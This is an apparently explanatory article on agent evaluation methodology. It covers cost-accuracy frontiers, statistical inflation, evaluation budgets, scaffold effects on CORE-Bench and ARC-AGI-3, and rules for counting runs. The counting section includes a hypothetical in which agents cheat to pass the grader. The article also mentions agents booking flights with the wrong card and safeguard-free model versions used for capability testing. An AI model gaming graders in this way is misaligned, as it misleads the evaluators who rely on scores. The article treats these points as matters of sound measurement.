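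Some of the largest differences came from the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower. Scaffolds built for one benchmark beat HAL's general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But the general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper, so both kinds may appear on a frontier.

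HAL also compared lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer of them. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far below the budgets of millions of tokens at which AISI found gains, so the two results don't conflict.

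A frontier covers only the agents tested so far. In the ICLR paper, every GAIA run used a scaffold called HF Open Deep Research, so the GAIA frontier consisted entirely of its runs. HAL later added its own general-purpose scaffold to that benchmark. Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research* page now lists 15 models run with the older scaffold, none of which are on the frontier.

### Leaderboards that publish frontiers now

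Princeton University's *HAL* is no longer current. According to its site, the team has paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. The newest model among its leading agents is Claude Opus 4.5. The site still has useful examples of dominance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, o3 with tools and o4-mini without them both scored 9.2%, but o3 cost $111.11 and o4-mini cost $1.74.

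Arena has a more recent frontier, based on what its users ask agents to do. Its vertical axis is a "net improvement" score, which draws on signals such as task completion and tool reliability. Arena (2026) listed 49 models on 13 August, and these were at the expensive end of its frontier:

| Model and setting | Net improvement | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 12.19% | $1.78 |
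| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 9.78% | $1.11 |
| GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | 8.90% | $0.97 |
| GPT 5.5 (High) | 7.73% | $0.74 |

None of these dominates another, but GPT 5.5 (xHigh) is slightly below the hull. A mix of the models just above and below it would score about 9.0% for the same $0.97, a tenth of a point more. That difference is far too small to base a decision on, which is a good reason to add error bars to a chart like this.

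Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* publishes a frontier for complete agent systems that were not tuned for particular benchmarks. The paper behind it, *General Agent Evaluation*, tested five agents with each of three models on six benchmarks and found that the choice of model explained 85 times as much of the variance as the choice of agent. The choice of scaffold made a bigger difference in HAL, perhaps because many of its scaffolds were built for the benchmark they were tested on.

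FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* covers agents that do research on the web. In the last step on its cost frontier, moving Claude Opus 4.6 from its low to its high setting raises accuracy from 53.1% to 55% and the cost per task from $0.24 to $0.55. Individual benchmark papers also draw such frontiers. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of building 3D games, found 4 of 32 combinations of model and scaffold on its frontier. It calls this a point-estimate frontier, meaning it is drawn from the measured averages with no allowance for error.

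### Why a frontier flatters lucky agents

Suppose ten agents all cost $1 per task and would all solve 50% of tasks in the long run. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, luck moves each score by about 5 points in either direction, and the best of the ten will score about 58% on average if their luck is independent. The frontier shows only that agent, at 58%, even though it would still solve 50% of tasks in the long run. This overestimate is smaller in practice because agents tend to fail on the same tasks, but it grows as more agents are tested at a similar price. Luck also affects measured cost, since an agent whose runs happened to be short looks cheaper than it is.

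Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on ordinary leaderboards that rank by score alone. They repeatedly draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement. For SWE-bench Verified, which has N = 500 tasks, each draw contains m = 268. They rank the agents on each draw and measure how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, multiplied by √(m/N), estimates how much the published top score is inflated. They use draws smaller than the benchmark because the ordinary version, with m = N, can give a wrong estimate when agents are nearly tied.

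Two agents tied for first on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. Of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. The two leaders each came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-place agent came first in 26%. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

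Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking the agents on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It can overshoot when the real differences between agents are about as large as the noise.

A frontier is roughly the set of best-scoring agents at each price, so each of its points probably has some of the same inflation, although Xu and colleagues didn't study frontiers with two axes. Testers can avoid most of it without a formula by using half the tasks to decide which agents are on the frontier and then publishing those agents' costs and scores from the other half. However, every published number is then based on half as many tasks.

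### Resampling tasks and runs

Testers can also estimate how secure each agent's place on the frontier is, using runs they already have:

1. Draw tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the benchmark. Use the same draw for every agent.
2. For each task drawn, draw again from each agent's runs on that task.
3. Recalculate every agent's average cost and accuracy, and work out the frontier and hull again.
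4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each agent is on each.

Using the same tasks for every agent matters because a draw full of hard tasks lowers all the scores together. Suppose B and C from the first table had one run each on 100 tasks. Both solved 46, only C solved another 12, and only B solved another 9, so C scored 58% and B scored 55%. C's lead depends only on the 21 tasks where their results differ. The lead disappears in about 30% of redraws, and B then dominates C because it costs half as much. A dot on a chart doesn't show this uncertainty, so the report could say that C was on the frontier in about 70% of redraws.

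*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) redrew the frontier 10,000 times for methods of shortening a model's reasoning, with reasoning length as the cost. The frontier had exactly the same members as the original in 30.8% to 95.3% of redraws, depending on the benchmark. On the least stable benchmark, the two original members still appeared in 91.2% and 99.8% of redraws. The set changed because other methods close to the frontier sometimes joined it. Testers should therefore publish how often each agent appears on the frontier, including agents just off it in the original.

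In *STARE* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about long videos, one method was on the frontier in about 61% of 18 test settings. Across the redraws, that share averaged about 50%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 67%.

The second step is only possible if each agent has several runs per task, which many agent benchmarks lack. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) had enough runs to resample both questions and trajectories. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) ran its commercial models once each, and it warns that their intervals reflect the choice of tasks, not the uncertainty from running the agents again. Resampling also can't reveal the shared conditions described in the previous section.

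### Reliability, delay and changing prices

One objection to these charts is that their two axes leave out things buyers care about, such as how consistent an agent is and how long it takes. Accuracy also doesn't show how harmful a failure is, since web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. There is evidence for the objection in HAL's own logs, where its researchers found agents booking flights with the wrong card.

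Testers could add more axes, since dominance works the same way with three or four. But an agent stays on the frontier if it beats each rival on at least one axis, so adding axes tends to put more agents on the frontier, until it includes almost all of them. If 20 agents' rankings on the different axes were unrelated, an average of 3.6 of them would be on a frontier with two axes, 7.3 with three and 11 with four.

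It is usually better to draw several two-axis charts than to add a third axis. FutureSearch publishes one frontier for cost and another for speed, and Kapoor and colleagues also plotted accuracy against time. The times have to come from realistic conditions. HAL's researchers list as a limitation that they ran so many agents in parallel that rate limits may have distorted the timings. A buyer with a firm requirement, such as a ten-minute limit, can drop every agent that fails it and draw the frontier for the rest. To show consistency, testers can put pass^k on the vertical axis instead of the success rate for one attempt.

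Average costs can hide a few very expensive tasks. Arena lets users redraw its frontier using the 25th, 50th or 95th percentile of task cost. None of these charts shows how much harm a failure does, so dangerous errors need a separate count.

Price changes are a more basic problem because they can redraw the whole frontier. HAL's paper notes that o3's price fell by 80% after its release. If D's price fell that much, it would cost $0.40 per task and dominate both B and C. Publishing token counts lets readers recalculate the chart. HAL also draws frontiers with tokens in place of dollars, and these look quite different. Opus 4.1 is on three of eight token frontiers but only one of eight dollar frontiers, because its price per token is high. Some conclusions still hold when prices change. In the HumanEval experiment, GPT-4 calls made up nearly all the cost of both warming and LATS, so the ratio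 between their costs would stay about the same at any price for GPT-4.

### When a user needs one ranking

A purchasing department may have to choose one agent, but a frontier doesn't identify a single best one. METR describes two common ways to reduce a capability curve to a single number. Evaluators can report the score at a high level of spending or the spending needed to reach a fixed score, though the second method gives no finite number for an agent that can't reach that score.

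These rules pick different winners among the four invented agents. D has the highest score, B is the cheapest that solves at least 55%, and C is the best single agent for $1.00 or less. Publishing only one of these rankings on a leaderboard means choosing the rule for its users.

A buyer who can put a value V on a solved task can rank agents by V × accuracy − cost. At $5 per solved task, B ranks first with a net gain of $2.25 per task, compared with $1.50 for D. At $20, D ranks first with $12.00, compared with $10.50 for B. If wrong answers do damage, the buyer can also subtract the expected cost of that damage. A leaderboard could let users enter these values and sort the agents by net gain, while still showing the frontier for anyone whose values differ.

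## Keeping the evaluation affordable

Measuring a capability curve with repeated runs can cost more than a small team can afford. Suppose testers run 100 tasks five times each, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run, and pay an average of $2 per million tokens. Those 500 runs could use up to 5 billion tokens and cost up to $10,000 for one model with one scaffold. Testing three models with two scaffolds each could cost up to $60,000.

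Most real bills would be lower, because many runs end before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues' agents reached the cap most often on TerminalBench, but even there only 34.5% of runs reached it without feedback. With feedback, 13% did, because about two-thirds ended with a correct answer first. Testers can estimate their own bill by running a random sample of 10 or 20 tasks and multiplying the average cost per run by the number of runs they plan.

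### What real evaluations cost

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) also cites a total of $46,000 and calls it an independent reproduction. That total isn't really independent, because Ndzomga, a co-author of HAL's paper, calculated it in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) by adding up HAL's own cost records after HAL had tested more agents.

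Those records are still the best public source on how much costs vary. The table shows what it cost to run one agent on each benchmark once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost | Median per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
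| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |

Benchmarks that involve training or running other models can cost much more. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, according to the EvalEval analysis. *InferenceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make language models run faster, costs $70 to $1,650. For GPT-5.5, it cost $102, including $48 to rent graphics processors, so an estimate based only on tokens would have missed nearly half the cost.

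HAL mostly ran each agent once per task. Eight runs per task would have cost about $320,000. According to the EvalEval analysis, academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This seems right for universities and journalists but less so for the UK's institute. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models ten times each on 398 tasks, for a total of 23,880 runs, which is more than HAL's original total. According to the same EvalEval analysis, if only AI companies can afford reliable tests, they will evaluate their own products with little outside checking.

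Its main remedy is for evaluators to share complete logs in a common format, so that a university doesn't pay again for runs that a company has already made. It claims that reusing each expensive run just once would save more than all other methods combined, but gives no calculation. Shared logs help only people who want the same model, scaffold and budget.

### Getting more from each run

A single run capped at 10M tokens can provide scores at 1M, 2M, 5M and 10M. Separate runs at those caps would use up to 18M tokens, so this saves up to 44%. *OfficeTown* (2026), a study of agents doing office work, drew its curves this way, scoring existing runs at five limits between 8 and 48 turns. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rerun the tasks under shorter limits, where an agent might behave differently. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, for example, an agent used a notice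 about its budget to stop in time.

Testers can also save large token budgets for the tasks that an agent fails with a small one. But rerunning those tasks from scratch gives the agent a second attempt as well as more tokens, which can inflate the score. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task at either 1M or 10M tokens. If testers rerun only the failures at 10M, the score rises to 75%, even though the extra tokens made no difference.

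Resuming the failed runs from where they stopped avoids this problem. If 34.5% of the 500 runs had reached the 10M cap, extending only those to 20M would cost at most $3,450, while repeating the whole evaluation at 20M could cost $20,000. To resume runs, the testers need to save each run's files and full record. If they can't, they should rerun a random sample of the solved tasks along with the failed ones, and report the second round as a separate result.

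### Fewer repeats

Cutting five runs per task to two reduces the maximum bill from $10,000 to $4,000. The loss of precision depends on how much tasks differ. Suppose the agent's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For n runs on each of T tasks, the standard error of the average score is

√((1/12 + 1/(6n)) / T)

The first term comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and the second from chance differences between runs of the same task. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.0 points with one run per task, 4.1 with two and 3.4 with five. Running 500 tasks once each takes as many runs as running 100 tasks five times each, but the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 3.4. If only the average score matters and more tasks are available, testers should usually add tasks before repeating runs.

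A single run per task can't show whether an agent is reliable, and a handful may be too few to plot its score against the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data science tasks, gave agents separate runs of 4, 10 and 20 minutes and took the median of five successful runs at each limit. Even so, 17 of its 40 curves fell at some point as the time limit rose. The paper suggests that stable curves for individual models need more runs. Taking the scores for every time limit from the same long runs would stop the curves from falling, but it wouldn't remove the noise.

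### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The number of runs doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, introduces optstop, free software from AISI that decides during an evaluation whether to continue:

1. The testers run the tasks in random order. As results come in, the software estimates the success rate and a 97% credible interval, which is a range that contains the true rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right.
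2. Testing stops when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. The software applies one such test to repeats of a single task and another to the whole benchmark.
3. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, the software can also stop.
4. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before the comparison. A string of failures can look like a precise estimate of zero when the agent would have succeeded on a later try.

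The whole-benchmark estimate assumes that the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a task with few runs towards the average, which keeps one lucky result from counting too much.

Pilditch tested the software in nine settings that differed in the type of scoring and the level of performance, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks repeated ten times. Six of the settings used the same model on the same writing benchmark. By stopping early, the software would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. For tasks scored as right or wrong, it would have saved between 59% and 84%.

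An agent evaluation would probably save less. None of the nine tests involved agents, and most agent evaluations don't have 2,000 trials to cut. In the invented evaluation with 100 tasks, if the chances of success are again spread evenly, all 500 runs would leave an interval about 8 points wide, even ignoring uncertainty about the choice of tasks, so a 5-point target would never be met. With a 10-point target, testing would stop after about 315 runs, saving a little over a third.

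The intervals can also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80%. The nine main tests never triggered the safeguard for low success rates, because even the weakest model scored about 5%, though Pilditch tested it separately. Evaluators looking for rare successes at a dangerous task should therefore also set a minimum number of runs.

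UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, directly supports rules like these. Its *Early Stopping* documentation suggests skipping further repeats of a task after consistent results, or concentrating runs on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. With the second approach, a plain average over all runs would give those tasks too much weight, so testers should average within each task first.

### Fewer tasks

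Ndzomga reduces the number of tasks by keeping only those that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. A standard measure of how informative a result is about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 5%, so a task that nearly every agent fails does little to distinguish between them.

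The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Across six HAL benchmarks, that would save about $450 of a typical $720 bill for one agent, assuming all tasks cost the same. The rankings changed little. Even with scaffolds not used to choose the tasks, the best selection method for each benchmark ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did much worse.

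The scores themselves were harder to recover, so Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set. The method also first needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and it failed on SciCode, where only four tasks fell in the middle range. According to the EvalEval analysis, some static question sets keep nearly the same rankings with 100 to 200 times less computation, compared with 2 to 3.5 times less for agent benchmarks.

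The filter suits a leaderboard better than a capability curve. It drops the hardest tasks, which are often the ones an agent solves only with a large budget. In a dangerous-capability test, this could remove the successes the test is meant to detect. A task's difficulty also depends on the budget, so tasks in the middle range at 1M tokens may be easy at 10M.

### When part of a benchmark is enough

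Sometimes testers only need to know whether agent A is better than agent B. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed public results as if testing had stopped early. At each stopping point, a decision rule gave one of three results: A was better by the required margin, A was not better by that margin, or the comparison was unresolved.

The main rule was to resample the results so far and draw a conclusion only if at most 5% of the resamples disagreed. It also required enough tasks from every group, such as every software project in SWE-bench. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if it met four targets: at most 5% wrong conclusions in each direction, at most 5% of cases concluded before the groups were covered, and at most 25% unresolved.

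| Benchmark | Any lead | Lead of more than 5 points | Lead of more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

For AppWorld, 15% is about 88 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, 90% is about 450, which saves very little. A quarter of the tasks was not enough there because the rule, although it already met the error targets, left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Loosening the group requirement by one task per group also made 75% of SWE-bench Lite sufficient for detecting any lead.

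Huang's results look less encouraging than Ndzomga's, but the two studies addressed different problems. Ndzomga's method has to order every pair of agents, even if it gets some wrong. In a ranking of many agents, plenty of those pairs are easy to order because one agent is strong and the other weak. Huang's rule can leave close comparisons undecided, but it fails if it does so too often.

Running the cheapest tasks first saves money but can hide large differences between agents. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up only 11.5% of the full cost, but it never included enough tasks from all three areas (airline, retail and telecom). When forced to decide from those tasks, the rule missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points, including both leads of more than 10. These figures come from only four agents, but the problem is likely to be more general,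 because cheap tasks tend to be short and similar. Testers can also make this mistake by accident. When tasks run in parallel, the short ones finish first, so a score read halfway through mostly reflects short tasks.

In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) extended the replay to more benchmarks. On OSWorld-Verified, where agents control a desktop computer, detecting any lead also took no more than 25% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, they cut off the evaluation by elapsed time rather than by number of tasks, and too many comparisons remained unresolved even at 95% of the full time. All these percentages describe past results on fixed sets of tasks, so a new pair of closely matched agents may need a larger share.

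### Forecasting the expensive end of the curve

If testers could predict the score at 10M tokens from runs of 1M, they could avoid most of the cost. So far, there is little reason to trust such predictions across benchmarks. In AISI's experiment, larger budgets helped a great deal on FrontierMath and hardly at all on HealthBench.

The shape of the curve also varies. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget produced roughly equal gains. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve other models through further training, and found that most gains on easier benchmarks came early. On HumanEval, the first half of the token budget added 51.8 points and the second half only 9.8, so extrapolating in a straight line from the first half would have overestimated the second half's gain about fivefold. On harder tasks, agents mostly spent the extra tokens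 refining their first strategy, and scores stopped rising.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a way to test forecasts. Each forecaster sees the first 5% to 20% of a run and predicts the best score at later points, with a range. The forecasters are three language models and a curve-fitting program, and the baseline assumes that the score won't improve. Testers could try the same method on their own finished runs before relying on a forecast.

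A cheaper compromise is to run a random fifth of the tasks at the full budget and use the results to check a forecast for the rest. In the invented evaluation, those runs would cost at most $2,000. The check has to use the model under test, because newer models can keep improving at budgets where older ones have stopped improving. Forecasts beyond the highest tested budget need stronger assumptions, especially for claims about risk.

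### What to state after taking a shortcut

Huang recommends that reports on partial evaluations give the required lead, the way testers chose the tasks, the group requirement, the decision rule and the permitted share of unresolved comparisons. Other shortcuts need similar details:

| Shortcut | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Reading one run at every budget | The cap, and what the agent knew about it |
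| Larger budgets for unsolved tasks only | Whether failed runs resumed or started again, and how many |
| Fewer repeats | Runs per task, and the uncertainty in the score |
| Stopping early | The rule and when the testers set it; planned and completed runs |
| Fewer tasks | How the testers chose them, and whether the score is measured or predicted for the full benchmark |
| Forecasting | Which points are forecasts, their ranges, and the error on runs with known results |

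A report on the invented evaluation could read: "We planned 500 runs. Under a rule we set beforehand, we stopped after 315, when the 97% interval was narrower than 10 points. We measured the scores at 1M, 5M and 10M tokens and forecast the score at 20M."

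## Disclosing the scaffold, the settings and the counting rules

Two laboratories can run the same model on the same tasks with the same token budget and publish very different scores. They may have put different software around the model, or one may have counted crashed runs as failures while the other excluded them. Readers can allow for such differences only if both reports describe them.

### How a new scaffold helped to solve CORE-Bench

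CORE-Bench Hard is a benchmark on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). In each of its 45 tasks, an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce some of the results. In late November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold for this benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it solved 78%.

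*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that HAL's team checked this result and found that the grader was also at fault. The grader accepted answers within a range based on three runs the team had done by hand. When those runs gave identical results, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Some tasks were also vague enough that a valid reading led to an answer that was marked wrong. The team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and dropped another because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and HAL declared the benchmark solved.

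The scaffold therefore added 36 points and the regrading another 17. The grading errors had been there from the start, but few people would have noticed them when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks.

The new scaffold didn't help every model. The table uses Kapoor's figures, except for the score for Opus 4.1 with Claude Code, which comes from HAL's *Claude Code* page. All the scores predate the regrading.

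| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by 9 points with CORE-Agent but loses by 36 with Claude Code. Opus 4.1 solves only four fewer tasks after the switch to Claude Code, which could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain is far too large to be luck. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Kapoor now doubts HAL's assumption that one scaffold could serve all models.

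### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests every model with a deliberately minimal scaffold called the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this scaffold limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output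 tokens.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning settings. This table shows four of them, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest $1,000. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
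|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two scores that lead ARC Prize's summary, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in both scaffold and reasoning setting. At the max setting, changing only the scaffold changes the score by about 36 points. The reasoning setting had a large effect with one scaffold and almost none with the other, so explaining a score requires reporting both the scaffold and the reasoning setting.

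Both scores are useful. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare given the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its own supplier built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels. Mixing them up can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

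OpenAI recommends that people compare models using the settings in its products. That suits a buyer who will use those products. But if every supplier chose its own settings, nobody could tell whether a better score came from the model or the settings.

### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

Both cases came to light because someone found a low score suspicious. People have less reason to investigate a high score, so such cases probably exaggerate how much scaffolds usually matter. The results of planned comparisons are more mixed.

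Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered his hypotheses and tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The planner-actor-rater scaffold assigns planning, acting and checking to separate roles. The third has the model write a whole plan before it can use any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

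On the harder questions, Opus was the most sensitive to the scaffold of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend on it less. Some of Opus's 28-point difference between scaffolds may come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

METR (2026) found no clear difference in time horizon between its own general-purpose scaffolds and the model developers' products. When METR resampled its results for Opus 4.5, the time horizon was longer with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, it was longer with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to respond.

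Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but made no measurable difference on METR's tasks. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark and on how good the scaffold it is compared with is.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the model, and not always in the way Starace found. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared Codex with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. Codex added about 4 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for nano, the smallest version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with Terminus-2, 3 points more than Anthropic had reported. Because the effect varies this much, readers can't apply a standard correction to a score whose scaffold they don't know.

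### When a better scaffold also spends more

A scaffold can raise a score just by making the agent work longer. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in an agent's prompts. The original told the agent to continue until it had completed the task, and the new one told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. No person read these reports; a script reminded the agent of its goal and told it to carry on.

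This change raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. On a set of maze games, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.2. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and went in both directions. The gains on the games also came with higher token use. Stopping to report may have helped the agent think more clearly, or the reminders may have kept it working longer. Rodionov says his experiments can't separate these two explanations.

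Testers can separate the effect of a new scaffold's design from the effect of its extra tokens by using the comparison at equal spending described earlier, in which the old scaffold gets the extra tokens too. Suppose an old scaffold solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens per task, and a new one solves 50% with 2 million. If the old scaffold solves 47% with 2 million, only 3 of the 10 points come from the new design. Testers who have a capability curve for each scaffold can make this comparison at any budget. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that comparisons at equal compute have raised the same doubt about multi-agent systems.

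Some gains pass this test easily. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. In Starace's study, the planner-actor-rater scaffold produced about 3,100 output tokens per attempt at the harder questions, averaged over the five models, compared with 4,800 for ReAct. METR was concerned that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it quadrupled the limit to 32 million, but the time horizon hardly changed.

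### Which settings to record

Zhu and Cai attribute a result to the combination of the model, the scaffold, the environment and the user who assigns the task. A report has to describe each in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

| Setting | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, supplier and dates of the runs | A supplier can change the model behind a name without notice |
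| Prompts | Full text, or a hash of it | One instruction changed ARC-AGI-3 scores by up to 7 points |
| Tools | Every tool and its version | A browser and a search tool give the agent different information |
| Context policy | What the scaffold keeps, summarizes or deletes, and when | Two such settings nearly tripled Sol's score |
| Retries | What triggers one, the maximum number, and what the agent keeps | A restart after a crash can turn into an extra attempt |
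| Sub-agents | How many, which models, and whether their tokens count towards the limit | They add work that the lead agent's log may omit |
| Reasoning setting | The setting's name and any token limit | Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness |
| Network access | None, a list of permitted sites, or open | The agent may find the answer online |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | An agent that refuses a task may still be able to do it |
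| Environment image | The image's digest | A name or version tag can later point to different software |
| Grader | Version, and any corrections by hand | Regrading added 17 points on CORE-Bench |
| Logs | What the testers kept and who can read it | Without logs, nobody can check for cheating |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A company that won't publish its prompt can publish the hash, and an auditor who later sees the prompt can confirm it is the same one. A digest does the same for the environment image, the package of files and software the agent works in.

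Retry rules need more detail than they usually get. Rodionov's software restarted a run up to ten times, mainly to recover from crashes, but this also gave further chances to agents that had repeatedly stopped without doing anything. Starace's software followed a safer rule, rerunning only attempts that had ended in a technical error and never those that had produced a wrong answer.

Software defaults can also give testers settings they didn't intend. Starace had planned to run every model with reasoning on, but his runs didn't specify a reasoning setting, so the testing software left it off. He kept it off for all the models because a pilot had shown that reasoning costs were unpredictable, and he disclosed the change. Anyone who read only the plan would have had the wrong setting for every score.

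### How to count runs that go wrong

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. The grader passes 55 of them, but in 5 of those the agent cheated. Another 27 end in a wrong answer, 8 hit the time limit, 4 end in a refusal and 6 crash because the supplier's server failed. If the testers count cheating as failure and include every run, the score is 50%. If they count it as success and leave out the refusals and crashes, the score is 55 out of 90, or 61%. Testers should choose the rule before they see the results, and publish the number of runs in each category so that readers can apply a different rule.

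Timeouts normally count as failures, because the time limit is part of the budget. But the report should specify whether the grader checks unfinished work. In Rodionov's Terminal-Bench runs it did, so an agent that ran out of time could still get full credit if its files were already correct. If the grader timed out, the score was zero. Delays caused by the supplier are a separate case. METR retried requests that had timed out so that a slow server didn't count against the agent.

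How an evaluation should count refusals depends on the claim it supports. For a buyer, a refusal is a failure because the agent hasn't done the job. For a dangerous capability, counting refusals as failures would understate what the model could do if someone later found a way around its safeguards. Testers can avoid this problem by switching the safeguards off. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

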